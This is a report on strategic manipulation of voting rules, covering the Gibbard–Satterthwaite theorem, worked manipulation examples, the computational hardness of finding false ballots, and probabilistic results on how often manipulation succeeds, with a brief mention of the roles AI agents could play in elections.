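# Strategic Manipulation of Voting and Social Choice by AI Agents

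## Voting rules and why almost all of them can be manipulated

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that departs from one's real preferences to get a better result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the most commonly cited example is the 2000 United States presidential election, in which many people who preferred the third-party candidate Ralph Nader voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore. Social choice theory, the field between economics and philosophy that studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, uses the term "manipulation" for strategic voting that succeeds. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule is open to manipulation.

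Manipulation by human voters has often been a remote concern, because doing it well takes some calculation and information about other people's ballots. Computer programs are good at calculation, and AI systems now advise voters and in some settings cast ballots themselves.

### Ballots, profiles and rules

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a set of ballots into a winner. The candidates can be people, tax rates or places to have dinner. A profile is the list of all voters' ballots in one election. A sincere ballot states the voter's true preferences. A voter manipulates the rule by casting an insincere ballot that gives a result they prefer to the one their sincere ballot would give. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain in this way.

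Four of the six rules that matter most in this report work as follows. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the m candidates. The first choice gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Under approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under instant runoff, voters also rank the candidates. The rule removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, and repeats until someone has a majority.

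Copeland's rule and minimax both compare every pair of candidates head to head, and the candidate whom more voters rank higher wins the comparison. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the highest number of wins minus losses. Minimax elects the candidate whose heaviest defeat is smallest. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, whenever there is one. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters hold the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

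All six rules can end in a tie, so each needs a tie-breaking procedure before it always yields a single winner.

### An election with seven voters

Take plurality, with ties going to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, and the following preferences.

| Voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 1 | C > B > A |

If everyone votes sincerely, A and B get three votes each, C gets one, and A wins the tie. The last voter likes C best and A least. If she votes insincerely for B, B wins by four to three, which she prefers to A winning.

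Sincere voting under plurality elects A, even though A loses head-to-head to both other candidates. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by four to three and C by six to one. Borda, instant runoff, Copeland and minimax would all have elected B from the sincere rankings, so the manipulation corrects a fault of plurality in this election.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a Borda count example with five voters and four candidates, where sincere ballots give C 10 points, A 9, D 6 and B 5. One voter, whose true ranking is A>C>B>D, already gives A the maximum number of points. But if she ranks C last and submits A>B>D>C, C drops to 8 points and A wins with 9.

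Instant runoff allows something stranger. Suppose eight voters rank A>B>C, five rank C>A>B and four rank B>C>A. B has the fewest first places and goes out, those four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by nine to eight. Now let two of A's eight supporters put B first. The first places are then six for A, six for B and five for C, so C goes out, and A beats B by eleven to six. A wins because two supporters ranked A lower. (This is a coalitional manipulation, one by several voters who coordinate their ballots. The profile is the encyclopedia's illustration of a different defect, that a candidate can lose by gaining support, read in reverse.)

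### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson thought it unlikely that any rule could make sincere voting always best, but they proved a result of this kind only for a restricted class of procedures (Vlek, *Allan Gibbard*, 2009). *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed the conjecture in general for voting without chance, and Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975.

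The theorem applies to rules that let voters submit any ranking, always pick exactly one winner, and are deterministic, so that the same profile of ballots always gives the same result. Any such rule with three or more possible winners is either manipulable or dictatorial. A rule is dictatorial if there is one fixed voter whose favourite among the possible winners is elected however the others vote. In symbols, let f be the rule and P₁, …, Pₙ the ballots. Unless f is dictatorial, there is some profile (P₁, …, Pₙ), some voter i and some false ballot Pᵢ′ such that voter i, whose true ranking is Pᵢ, prefers f(P₁, …, Pᵢ′, …, Pₙ) to f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ).

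Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a direct proof of this result that the economist Arunava Sen published in 2001. Sen assumes a strategy-proof rule and looks for the dictator.

Suppose a rule that cannot be manipulated elects A, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving anyone from below A to above A. A must still win. To see why, suppose B won instead. If her old ballot ranked B above A, a voter with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. If it ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old ballot. Either way, someone could manipulate the rule. Now suppose A wins on some set of ballots. A still wins if every voter moves A to the top, so A must win whenever everyone ranks A first. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) contains the same short argument. It also follows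 that B cannot win when every voter ranks A above B.

Now suppose there are only two voters, the first with A on top and the second with B. The winner has to be A or B. To see why, suppose C wins, and we then move B up to second place on the first voter's ballot. Only B has moved, so the winner must now be B or C, since any other change would let a voter manipulate the result. Both voters rank B above C, so B wins. By the same reasoning, if we start from the original ballots and instead move A up to second place on the second voter's ballot, A wins. But if we make both moves together, the first step requires both A and B to win, which is a contradiction.

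So whenever the two voters' top choices differ, one of them gets their way. Suppose the first voter's top choice is A, the second's is B, and A wins. If the first voter moves C to the top of her ranking and changes nothing else, the winner must be A or C. The winner must also be one of the two top choices, C or B, so C wins. A mirror-image argument shows that she still gets her way when the second voter changes his top choice to a third candidate. Alternating these changes leads from her A against his B to A against C, then B against C, then B against A, and so on through every possible disagreement, so she always gets her way and is a dictator.

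That chain needs a third candidate. With only A and B, a voter has no other candidate to switch to, and the rule "A wins unless both voters choose B" is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

For larger electorates, the proof is by induction. If two voters are treated as a block that always votes alike, the resulting rule has one voter fewer and is still strategy-proof, so by the induction hypothesis it has a dictator. If the dictator is outside the block, that person is also a dictator under the original rule. If the dictator is the block, fixing everyone else's ballots leaves a two-voter rule, and the two-voter result implies that one member of the block dictates the outcome. It must be the same member whatever the other ballots are, since otherwise some third voter could profit by changing their ballot to shift control from one member to the other.

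There are other proofs of this result. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) use blocking coalitions, groups of voters who can keep a candidate from winning by all ranking another candidate higher. Gibbard himself used the rule's choices to build a ranking of all the candidates, then applied Arrow's theorem, an earlier result by the economist Kenneth Arrow that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few mild-looking conditions.

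### Ballots that are not rankings

The theorem as stated does not cover approval voting, whose ballots are not rankings, but Gibbard proved a broader result in the same 1973 paper that does. It applies to what he called game forms, which are procedures without chance in which each participant picks an action from some set and the actions together determine an outcome. Plurality, approval voting and a series of committee votes are all game forms. An action is dominant for a participant if it serves their preferences at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has three or more possible outcomes and gives every participant a dominant action for every preference they might have, then it has a dictator, here meaning a participant who can force any possible outcome.

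Under approval voting with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, the best ballot for a voter who prefers A to B and B to C depends on what the other two do. If one approves only B and the other approves A and B, she should approve only A, because approving B as well would make B win. If one approves only C and the other approves B and C, she has to approve B, or C wins. Neither ballot is clearly a lie, since both "A" and "A and B" fit her ranking. As Vlek points out, a game form does not specify which action is honest, so we can speak of manipulation only after adding an account of honesty. The wider theorem therefore shows that voters will face a strategic choice, but not necessarily one between truth and falsehood.

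Voters can also manipulate rules that use graded ballots. Majority judgement elects the candidate with the highest median grade. The economists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki argued that it gives voters good reason to grade truthfully, because exaggerating a grade often leaves the median unchanged. That argument holds for a voter who wants each candidate's final grade to be accurate, but not for one who cares about who wins. In another five-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, B wins with a median of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and one voter's true grades are 2 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. If she raises her grade for A to 4, A's median rises from 2 to 4 and A beats B, the candidate she likes least.

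### The ways out and what they cost

A voting rule may avoid manipulation if it fails one of the theorem's conditions. The simplest way is to have only two options. Under majority rule between two candidates, voting for the one you like less can only hurt you. Problems arise when there are more than two candidates at first and someone has to narrow them down. Suppose three voters rank the candidates B>D>C>A, A>B>D>C and C>A>B>D. A chairman can put A against B, then the winner A against C, then the winner C against D. D wins, although all three voters prefer B to D. Each vote is between two options, but the order of the votes decides the result. Voters can also again have reason to vote strategically, because the series as a whole has more than two possible outcomes.

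Dictatorship is strategy-proof and needs little comment. Nobody else's ballot counts, so nobody else has a reason to falsify it.

A more attractive way out is to drop the assumption that voters may hold any ranking. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the candidates on a line, such as from left to right or from low taxes to high, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. For an odd number of voters, the median rule orders the voters by their favourites and elects the middle voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the winner's right, which moves the result further away from her. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it always elects the Condorcet winner. The seven voters above have single-peaked preferences on the line A, B, C.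 The fourth voter in this order favours B, so the median rule elects B, and the lone supporter of C has no reason to vote for anyone else.

Real preferences need not fit on a line, however, and no line fits the three voters with the majority cycle. An election authority could reject every ballot that is not single-peaked, but Conitzer and Walsh remark in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that this only forces voters to manipulate.

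Another way to prevent manipulation is to use chance. Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects the candidate at the top of it. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, so you have no reason to put anyone but your true favourite first. Another method is to draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), called such schemes "unattractive" but showed that there is nothing much better. Every strategy-proof rule that mixes ranked ballots with chance is a lottery over rules of two kinds: those in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and those in which only two fixed candidates can win. With three or more candidates, the only such rules that never elect a candidate whom everybody ranks below the same rival are lotteries over dictators.

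In the seven-voter election, random dictatorship elects A and B with probability 3/7 each and C with probability 1/7. A therefore has the same chance as B, even though A loses every head-to-head vote and B wins them all. Drawing a random pair does better here, electing B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, but in other elections it may draw two candidates everybody dislikes.

A voting rule could also return a set of tied winners without breaking the tie. Conitzer and Walsh report that some such rules are strategy-proof under particular assumptions about how voters compare sets. But most elections must produce a single winner, and once a fixed or random procedure picks one from the set, the impossibility results apply again.

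### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that under any ordinary rule, there is at least one profile in which some voter could gain from a false ballot. It does not establish how common such profiles are. In a large electorate, a single ballot seldom changes the outcome.

Even when a false ballot would help a voter, she may not be able to find it. Finding it is trivial under plurality, but under some rules, including instant runoff, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm is fast on all inputs unless P equals NP. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) also says that a successful manipulator must know her own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the rule works, which is difficult outside a small committee. These requirements may be slightly too strict, since the lone voter in the seven-voter election needs only a good guess that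 A and B are tied and C is far behind.

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation harms the group. The old complaint is that it is dishonest. When Jean-Charles de Borda heard that voters could exploit his count, he replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men". Dowding and van Hees answer that much strategic voting is not dishonest in any troubling sense. The Nader supporter who votes for Gore wants Gore to win, given what is feasible, much as someone who buys beer because champagne is too expensive does want the beer. They call this sincere manipulation and argue that plurality permits no other kind. By that standard, the seventh voter above manipulates sincerely, but the Borda voter who ranks C below candidates she likes less does not. They also cite the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who showed that in some committee procedures, strategic voting by everyone can lead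 to results that all members prefer to those of naive voting.

Conitzer and Walsh list practical harms of strategic voting, apart from any concern about honesty. A candidate whom most voters like may lose because everybody expects that candidate to lose, and nobody can tell from the returns how popular the candidate was. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than badly informed ones. Voters also put effort into outguessing one another that they could have put into something useful. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) adds that if everyone strategises and many guess wrong, the winner may not represent the voters' wishes at all.

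Dowding and van Hees, who defend manipulation, concede that unequal information and understanding may be a real problem. They hope that the chance to manipulate will encourage people to learn about the procedure and about each other. That hope is reasonable if the means of manipulating are spread fairly evenly, but much less so if a few participants have far better tools than the rest.

The theorem applies whether or not the voters are human, and an AI system can play several roles in an election. It can be a manipulator's tool, searching for a false ballot that gets the manipulator a better outcome. It can vote according to its own preferences or instructions, or as a delegate for a person, its principal. It can advise a human on which ballot to cast. It can control many fake voters at once, which overcomes the limited influence of a single ballot. It can also belong to a group of AI agents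 that settle their disagreements by voting among themselves.

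## Computational hardness as a protection against manipulation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot, but the voter still has to find that ballot. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that the difficulty of this search could protect elections. They looked for a voting rule under which anyone can count the ballots quickly, but finding a profitable false ballot takes far too long, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. They compared this with cryptography, where only the intended reader should be able to decipher a message easily.

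Computational hardness would be especially useful as a protection where the voters are computer programs. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, point out that an expert has to write a strategic voting program only once, and any number of people can then use copies of it. Programs are also likely to vote in more anonymous settings, with less social pressure to be honest.

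### What NP-hardness means

In computer science, a problem is a general question with many possible inputs. The manipulation problem for a given voting rule is to decide, given everyone else's ballots and a candidate p, whether there is a ballot that makes p win. An algorithm is considered efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and the class P contains the problems that have such an algorithm. Trying every ballot is not efficient, because the number of possible rankings grows too quickly. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, ten allow 3.6 million, and twenty allow 2.4 billion billion. At twenty candidates, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more candidates in the same time.

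NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution efficiently. Manipulation is in NP under any voting rule for which one can compute the winner efficiently, since one can add the proposed ballot to the others and see who wins. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists take this as a sign that none exists, although whether P equals NP is still an open question.

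Researchers usually prove a problem NP-hard by reduction, which means giving an efficient procedure that converts every input of a known NP-hard problem into an input of the new problem with the same answer. Any efficient algorithm for the new problem could then be used to solve the known one efficiently too.

### An algorithm that finds the false ballot

Bartholdi and his co-authors hoped to show that manipulation is computationally hard, but they first showed that it is easy for a single manipulator under many rules. Their greedy algorithm fills the manipulator's ballot one place at a time and never revises a choice. It starts by ranking p, the candidate the manipulator wants to win, first. For each later place, it picks any remaining candidate who can be ranked there without preventing p from winning. If there is no such candidate, no ballot can elect p under these rules.

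Suppose four voters have cast the ballots b>a>p>c (twice), p>b>a>c and c>a>p>b under the Borda count. This gives b 8 points, a 7, p 6 and c 3. Ties again go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The fifth voter's true ranking is p>b>a>c. If she votes sincerely, b beats p 10 points to 9.

The algorithm puts p first, which brings p to 9 points. Second place is worth two points, which would bring b to 10, ahead of p, and a to 9, where a would win the tie with p. c would have only 5, so the algorithm puts c second. Third place is worth one point, which would bring b to 9, where b would win the tie with p. a would have only 8, so the algorithm puts a third and b last. Of the 24 possible ballots, only this one, p>c>a>b, elects p, with 9 points against 8 each for a and b.

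The algorithm always finds a ballot that elects p if one exists. Suppose it got stuck with some candidates unplaced even though such a ballot exists. Let u be the unplaced candidate whom that successful ballot ranks highest. If the algorithm put u in the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below u, and the successful ballot also ranks them below u. So u would score no more than on the successful ballot, and p, in first place, would score no less. Since p beats u on the successful ballot, p would beat u here too, so the algorithm could have placed u and was not stuck.

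This argument works for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that a ballot affects a candidate's score only through the set of rivals ranked below that candidate, and that enlarging this set never lowers the score. Plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and minimax all meet these conditions. Mixtures of their scores do too, which means that a complicated formula is not enough to stop a manipulator. Bartholdi and colleagues give the deliberately elaborate example of a third of the Borda score plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the minimax score.

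### Rules that resist a single manipulator

The greedy algorithm fails when the order of two candidates can affect the score of a third. Bartholdi and colleagues found an example in chess tournaments, which rank players by something close to Copeland's rule and break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied player has beaten. They call this tie-break second-order Copeland. In an election that uses it, ranking x above y can help whichever of the leading candidates has beaten x.

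They proved manipulation NP-complete under this rule by a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true". In the election they construct, the manipulator's preferred candidate p shares the lead with one candidate for each condition. Each variable has two further candidates who are tied with each other, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of them wins their comparison. With k variables, there are 2^k ways to settle these comparisons. Each condition's candidate has beaten three of the variable candidates, and catches p on the tie-break only if all three win their comparisons. The manipulator must therefore make at least one of the three lose for every condition, which is possible exactly when the variables can meet all the conditions.

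Instant runoff matters more, because countries use it for public elections. Technical papers usually call it single transferable vote, or STV, a name that also covers a version for filling several seats. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating it is NP-hard even for one voter. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) gives a version of the proof that starts from the exact cover problem, which is to decide, given 3k objects and a list of n triples of them, whether some k of the triples include every object exactly once.

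In the corresponding election, p has 12n first places and the main rival, w, has 12n − 1. Each object has a candidate with 12n − 2 first places, whose supporters all rank w second. If any object's candidate goes out before w, w inherits those ballots and p loses. For each triple, the manipulator can decide which of two minor candidates goes out early. One choice passes two votes to the candidate for each of the triple's three objects, which is enough for them to outlast w. The other passes two votes to an extra candidate, who also has to outlast w and needs n − k such transfers to do so. The manipulator can therefore pick at most k triples, and they have to cover all 3k objects. Her one ballot moves from one minor candidate to the next as they go out, deciding each choice in turn. The hard part is knowing which of the 2^n combinations to aim for.

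Successive eliminations seem to be a common source of hardness. Conitzer and Walsh report that manipulating Borda, which is computationally easy for one manipulator, becomes NP-hard if the rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recounts.

### Two manipulators under the Borda count

In 2011 two groups of researchers proved that ordinary Borda is also NP-hard to manipulate when two manipulators must coordinate. Both manipulators rank p, their preferred candidate, first. Each rival's room is the number of points it can receive from their ballots without overtaking p. A lone manipulator can give the most points to the rivals with the most room, but two manipulators must find a pair of rankings whose combined points stay within every rival's room.

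Suppose there are three rivals with room for two points each. Two identical ballots would give one of them four points, so the second manipulator must rank the rivals in the reverse of the first manipulator's order, which gives each rival exactly two. This case is simple, but Menton and Singh explain that with many rivals, unequal room and no points to spare, the task is equivalent to an NP-hard matching problem.

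A second manipulator has the same effect under several other rules, including minimax and variants of Copeland's rule in which a tie between two candidates is worth more or less than half a win (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010, *AI's War on Manipulation*). But coordination is not difficult under Schulze's rule, which compares candidates through chains of head-to-head victories and is used by the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) proved that if a coalition can make a candidate a winner under this rule, it can do so with identical ballots, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding that ballot for any number of manipulators.

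### Elections with few candidates

The proofs so far all assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. An election with five candidates allows only 120 rankings, so a manipulator can try them all.

A coalition whose members have equal votes also gets little protection. It does not matter which member casts which ballot, so a coalition of n members only has to decide how many of them cast each of the m! rankings. That leaves at most (n + 1)^(m!) combinations, which for a fixed number of candidates is a polynomial in n. (The theory is generous here, since with four candidates the exponent is already 24.)

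Conitzer and colleagues therefore studied weighted votes, such as those of shareholders or of parties that vote as blocs in a parliament, where it matters who casts which ballot. They worked out how many candidates are needed for manipulation by a weighted coalition to become NP-complete. The rules they studied include veto, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins, plurality with a runoff between the top two, and knockout tournaments of head-to-head votes.

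| Rule | Candidates needed for hardness |
|---|---|
| Borda, veto, instant runoff, plurality with runoff | 3 |
| Copeland, minimax | 4 |
| Knockout tournament, draw made at random after the vote | 7 |
| Plurality; knockout tournament with a known draw | never hard |

Under Copeland or minimax with three candidates, and under the random knockout with up to six, any coalition that can succeed can do so with identical ballots, so it has few options to check. With one more candidate, it may have to divide its weight between different ballots in exactly the right proportions. Small details of a rule can change the number of candidates at which manipulation becomes hard. According to Conitzer and Walsh, a coalition that wants candidate p to be the sole winner under Copeland's rule with three candidates faces an NP-hard problem if tied pairwise comparisons earn no points, and an easy one if they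 earn any other amount.

The table covers manipulation to elect a particular candidate. Keeping a particular candidate out is often much easier. Under Borda, veto, Copeland and minimax, the coalition can take each rival in turn, put that rival first and the unwanted candidate last on all its ballots, and count the votes. If none of these attempts works, no other ballots will work either. The hardness of electing a candidate under Borda therefore does not hinder a coalition that mainly wants to stop someone. Under instant runoff and plurality with runoff, keeping a candidate out is also NP-complete with three or more candidates.

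### A proof for the veto rule

The proof for veto is a reduction from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Let the numbers be k₁, k₂, … with sum 2K, so that each group must add up to K.

We turn the list into an election with three candidates, p, a and b. The manipulators want p to win. Each number in the list corresponds to one manipulator with twice that number as their weight, so the manipulators have a total weight of 4K. The other voters have a total weight of 2K − 1 and all veto p.

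If the list splits evenly, the manipulators who correspond to one group veto a and the rest veto b. Each rival then has vetoes of total weight 2K and p has 2K − 1, so p wins.

Suppose the manipulators can elect p. Then a and b must each receive vetoes of weight at least 2K − 1 from them. All the manipulators' weights are even, so a and b must each receive at least 2K. The manipulators have only 4K in total, so each rival receives exactly 2K and no manipulator vetoes p. Halving the weights gives two groups of numbers that each add up to K. The manipulators can therefore elect p if and only if the list splits evenly, so an efficient way to manipulate veto elections would also solve PARTITION efficiently.

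The list {3, 1, 2, 2} adds up to 8, so K is 4. The manipulators have weights 6, 2, 4 and 4, and the other voters' vetoes against p have a total weight of 7. If the manipulators with weights 6 and 2 veto a and the other two veto b, then a and b each have vetoes of weight 8, and p wins. The list {5, 1, 1, 1} also adds up to 8, but the manipulators' weights are 10, 2, 2 and 2. If the manipulator with weight 10 vetoes a, the others can put at most 6 on b, so b wins. Likewise, a wins if she vetoes b.

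These examples are easy because the numbers are small, and PARTITION is only hard when they are large. A coalition can go through its members one by one and list every total weight that the members so far could put on *a*. For weights 6, 2, 4 and 4, the list starts as {0, 6}, then becomes {0, 2, 6, 8}. The list never has more entries than the total weight plus one, so the method is quick unless the weights are enormous. Faliszewski and Procaccia remark that PARTITION is easy to solve in a large majority of practical settings.

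### What the proofs assume

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most inputs are easy to solve. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness because it does not establish how many elections are manipulable. They also accepted that their idea would have less practical value if there were effective heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. Later researchers found many such heuristics.

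The hardness results also require either many candidates or voters with unequal weights. A mayoral election by instant runoff with six candidates has neither, so a manipulator who knew the other ballots would have 720 rankings to test.

A manipulator would not know the other ballots, but most hardness proofs assume that she does. This is the cautious assumption for a hardness result. Full knowledge is a special case of what a manipulator might know, so if the problem is hard in that case, the general problem is hard too. Faliszewski and Procaccia caution that a manipulator who knows less may also want less, and might be content with a ballot that usually helps.

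Uncertainty about other votes can even make an easy manipulation problem hard. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm start from an NP-hard problem in which a weighted coalition tries to elect a candidate p. They replace each coalition member with an independent voter of the same weight who is equally likely to cast any ranking, so p has some chance of winning if and only if the coalition could have elected p. Deciding whether p's chance is above zero is therefore NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a lone manipulator can give p a chance. The problem stays hard without weights if, for example, five voters who always vote alike replace a voter of weight five. So a single voter with an unweighted vote can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates.

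This protection is probably weaker than it sounds. The proof depends on distinguishing a chance of zero from a very small one. A real manipulator could simulate the election several thousand times with each ballot she is considering and ignore any chance too small to show up in the results.

*Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) studies manipulators who know part of each voter's ranking, for example that someone prefers a to b but not where c belongs. For a single manipulator, deciding whether some ballot elects the manipulator's preferred candidate under at least one way of completing the rankings is NP-complete under minimax, Copeland and several other rules, including the one under which each voter approves exactly two candidates. Deciding whether some ballot elects that candidate under every completion is easy for a single manipulator under most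 of the rules studied, with Copeland as the exception. In these results, missing information adds more hardness to the less useful problem, because a ballot that works under every completion is much more useful to a manipulator than one that works under only one in millions.

### When preferences lie on a line

The reductions also assume that voters may submit any ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, some of the elections used in the proofs cannot occur, so the hardness can disappear. Faliszewski and Procaccia note that such preferences often arise in practice.

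The veto rule with three candidates is the simplest case. If all ballots have to fit the line, nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so that candidate gets no vetoes and wins, or at worst ties with another candidate who has no vetoes. The manipulators can no longer choose freely between vetoing a and vetoing b, so they have no weights to balance.

This also depends on the manipulators' ballots fitting the line. Suppose the order is p, a, b. The other voters in the PARTITION proof all rank p last, which fits that order. If the manipulators may submit any ranking, some of them can veto a, which does not fit the order, and the proof still works. Veto can therefore remain hard to manipulate even when the other voters' preferences fit the line. To remove the hardness, someone must also reject ballots that do not fit, or the manipulators must avoid casting them for fear of detection.

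Toby Walsh, who began the study of manipulation with single-peaked preferences in 2007, showed that instant runoff remains NP-hard for a weighted coalition to manipulate under this restriction, even with only three candidates.

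## How heuristics, solvers and AI systems find manipulations despite hardness

Walsh's theorem, like the other hardness results, concerns only the worst case. It can hold even if 99 elections in 100 are easy to manipulate. How well hardness protects elections therefore depends on how often ordinary elections are open to manipulation and how long a reasonable program takes to find the right ballot.

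### How often a random ballot succeeds

The crudest method is to submit a random ballot. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves a lower bound on how often this works under impartial culture, the assumption that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. With three candidates and a neutral rule (one that treats all candidates alike), a random replacement ballot for a random voter in a random profile gives that voter a better result with probability at least C′ε²/n. Here n is the number of voters, C′ is a constant, and ε is the rule's distance from dictatorship, meaning the share of profiles on which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship.

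Three candidates allow only six ballots, so a manipulator could try them all anyway. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the theorem to neutral rules with q candidates, where q is four or more. They proved that the share of manipulable profiles is at least

10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰.

The factor ε² is there because a rule that nearly always elects one fixed voter's favourite gives voters few opportunities to manipulate. The factor n⁻³ means that doubling the electorate divides the guaranteed share by eight. Some decline with n is unavoidable, since under plurality a single voter can change the result only when the leaders are tied or nearly tied, and that becomes rarer as the electorate grows. The factor q⁻³⁰ makes the guaranteed share inversely proportional to the thirtieth power of the number of candidates, and Isaksson and colleagues do not know whether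 the true share has to fall with q at all. The 10⁻⁴ is a constant left over from the proof.

The proof uses the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It treats each profile as a point, joined to the profiles that differ from it in one ballot. If the rule is far from a dictatorship, there are many joined pairs where the winner switches between A and B (the A–B boundary), and many others where it switches between C and D (the C–D boundary). Isaksson and colleagues draw a path from each A–B switch to each C–D switch. Each path must leave one boundary for the other at some point, and near that point at least three different candidates win on almost the same ballots. The original theorem guarantees a manipulable profile nearby. Each manipulable profile can account for only a limited number of paths, so there must be many such profiles.

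The bound matters to a manipulator because it is polynomial. Isaksson and colleagues also showed that shuffling four neighbouring candidates on a random voter's ballot benefits that voter with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴q³⁴). The number of attempts needed to find a manipulation therefore grows no faster than a polynomial in n and q, while the number of possible rankings grows much faster.

For plurality with 100 voters and four candidates, ε is about 0.7, and the theorem guarantees only that at least a fraction of roughly 4 × 10⁻²⁹ of profiles are manipulable. The true share is on the order of 1/√n, or about a tenth. The theorem therefore rules out a rule whose manipulable profiles become exponentially rare, but its bound is too loose to estimate the risk in a real election.

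Neutrality is also a restriction. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates. The tie-break has to favour one of the candidates or one of the voters, so a rule that treats all voters alike cannot always treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes the condition but gives a weaker bound of ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) for k candidates, where ε now measures the distance from all strategy-proof rules. In the example with 100 voters and four candidates, this is below 10⁻²⁷². Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise the bound, because they only wanted to show that it is polynomial.

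Friedgut and colleagues name two further gaps. Real votes are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a small minority of voters can manipulate successfully. Repeated attempts do not help a voter who has nothing to gain from manipulating her own election.

### The square-root threshold for coalitions

A coalition is much more likely to succeed than a lone voter, and its size alone usually determines whether it can. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin to choose between two candidates. The winner's lead will typically be around 100 votes, the square root of 10,000, because most of the random variation cancels out. A coalition of 1,000 can nearly always overturn such a lead, but a coalition of ten rarely can.

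Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved a general version of this in 2007 for rules that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended it to a class containing almost every common rule, including instant runoff. As the electorate grows, a coalition's chance of changing the result tends to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than √n, and the chance that it can elect any candidate it likes tends to one if it grows faster. According to Faliszewski and Procaccia, the winning ballots under the points rules are also trivial to find, because every member ranks the preferred candidate first and the coalition divides the last places about equally among the rivals.

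This left coalitions of about √n members, where hard cases might still have been common. In many NP-hard problems, the difficult inputs cluster around a sharp jump from "almost never possible" to "almost always possible". Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that for coalitions of c√n members, the probability of success instead rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases. They take this as a sign that manipulation is easy here too, because smooth transitions tend to occur in easy problems. That pattern has been observed, but no theorem establishes it.

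The proof also gives an explicit coalition size that is sufficient under any rule that treats voters alike. With three candidates, uniformly random votes and a 90% chance of success, this size is about 386√n, where n is the number of voters. That exceeds the entire electorate unless there are at least 149,000 voters, so experiments are needed to find the practical threshold.

All these results assume that votes are independent and that the race stays close as the electorate grows. If one candidate leads in public opinion, say by 55% to 45%, the margin grows in proportion to the number of voters n, and a coalition of √n members becomes too small to change the result.

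### Walsh's search for hard elections

Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, points out that theorems about electorates that grow without limit do not settle what happens in an election with fifty voters. He therefore generated thousands of elections and measured how long a good program took to manipulate each one or prove that manipulation was impossible.

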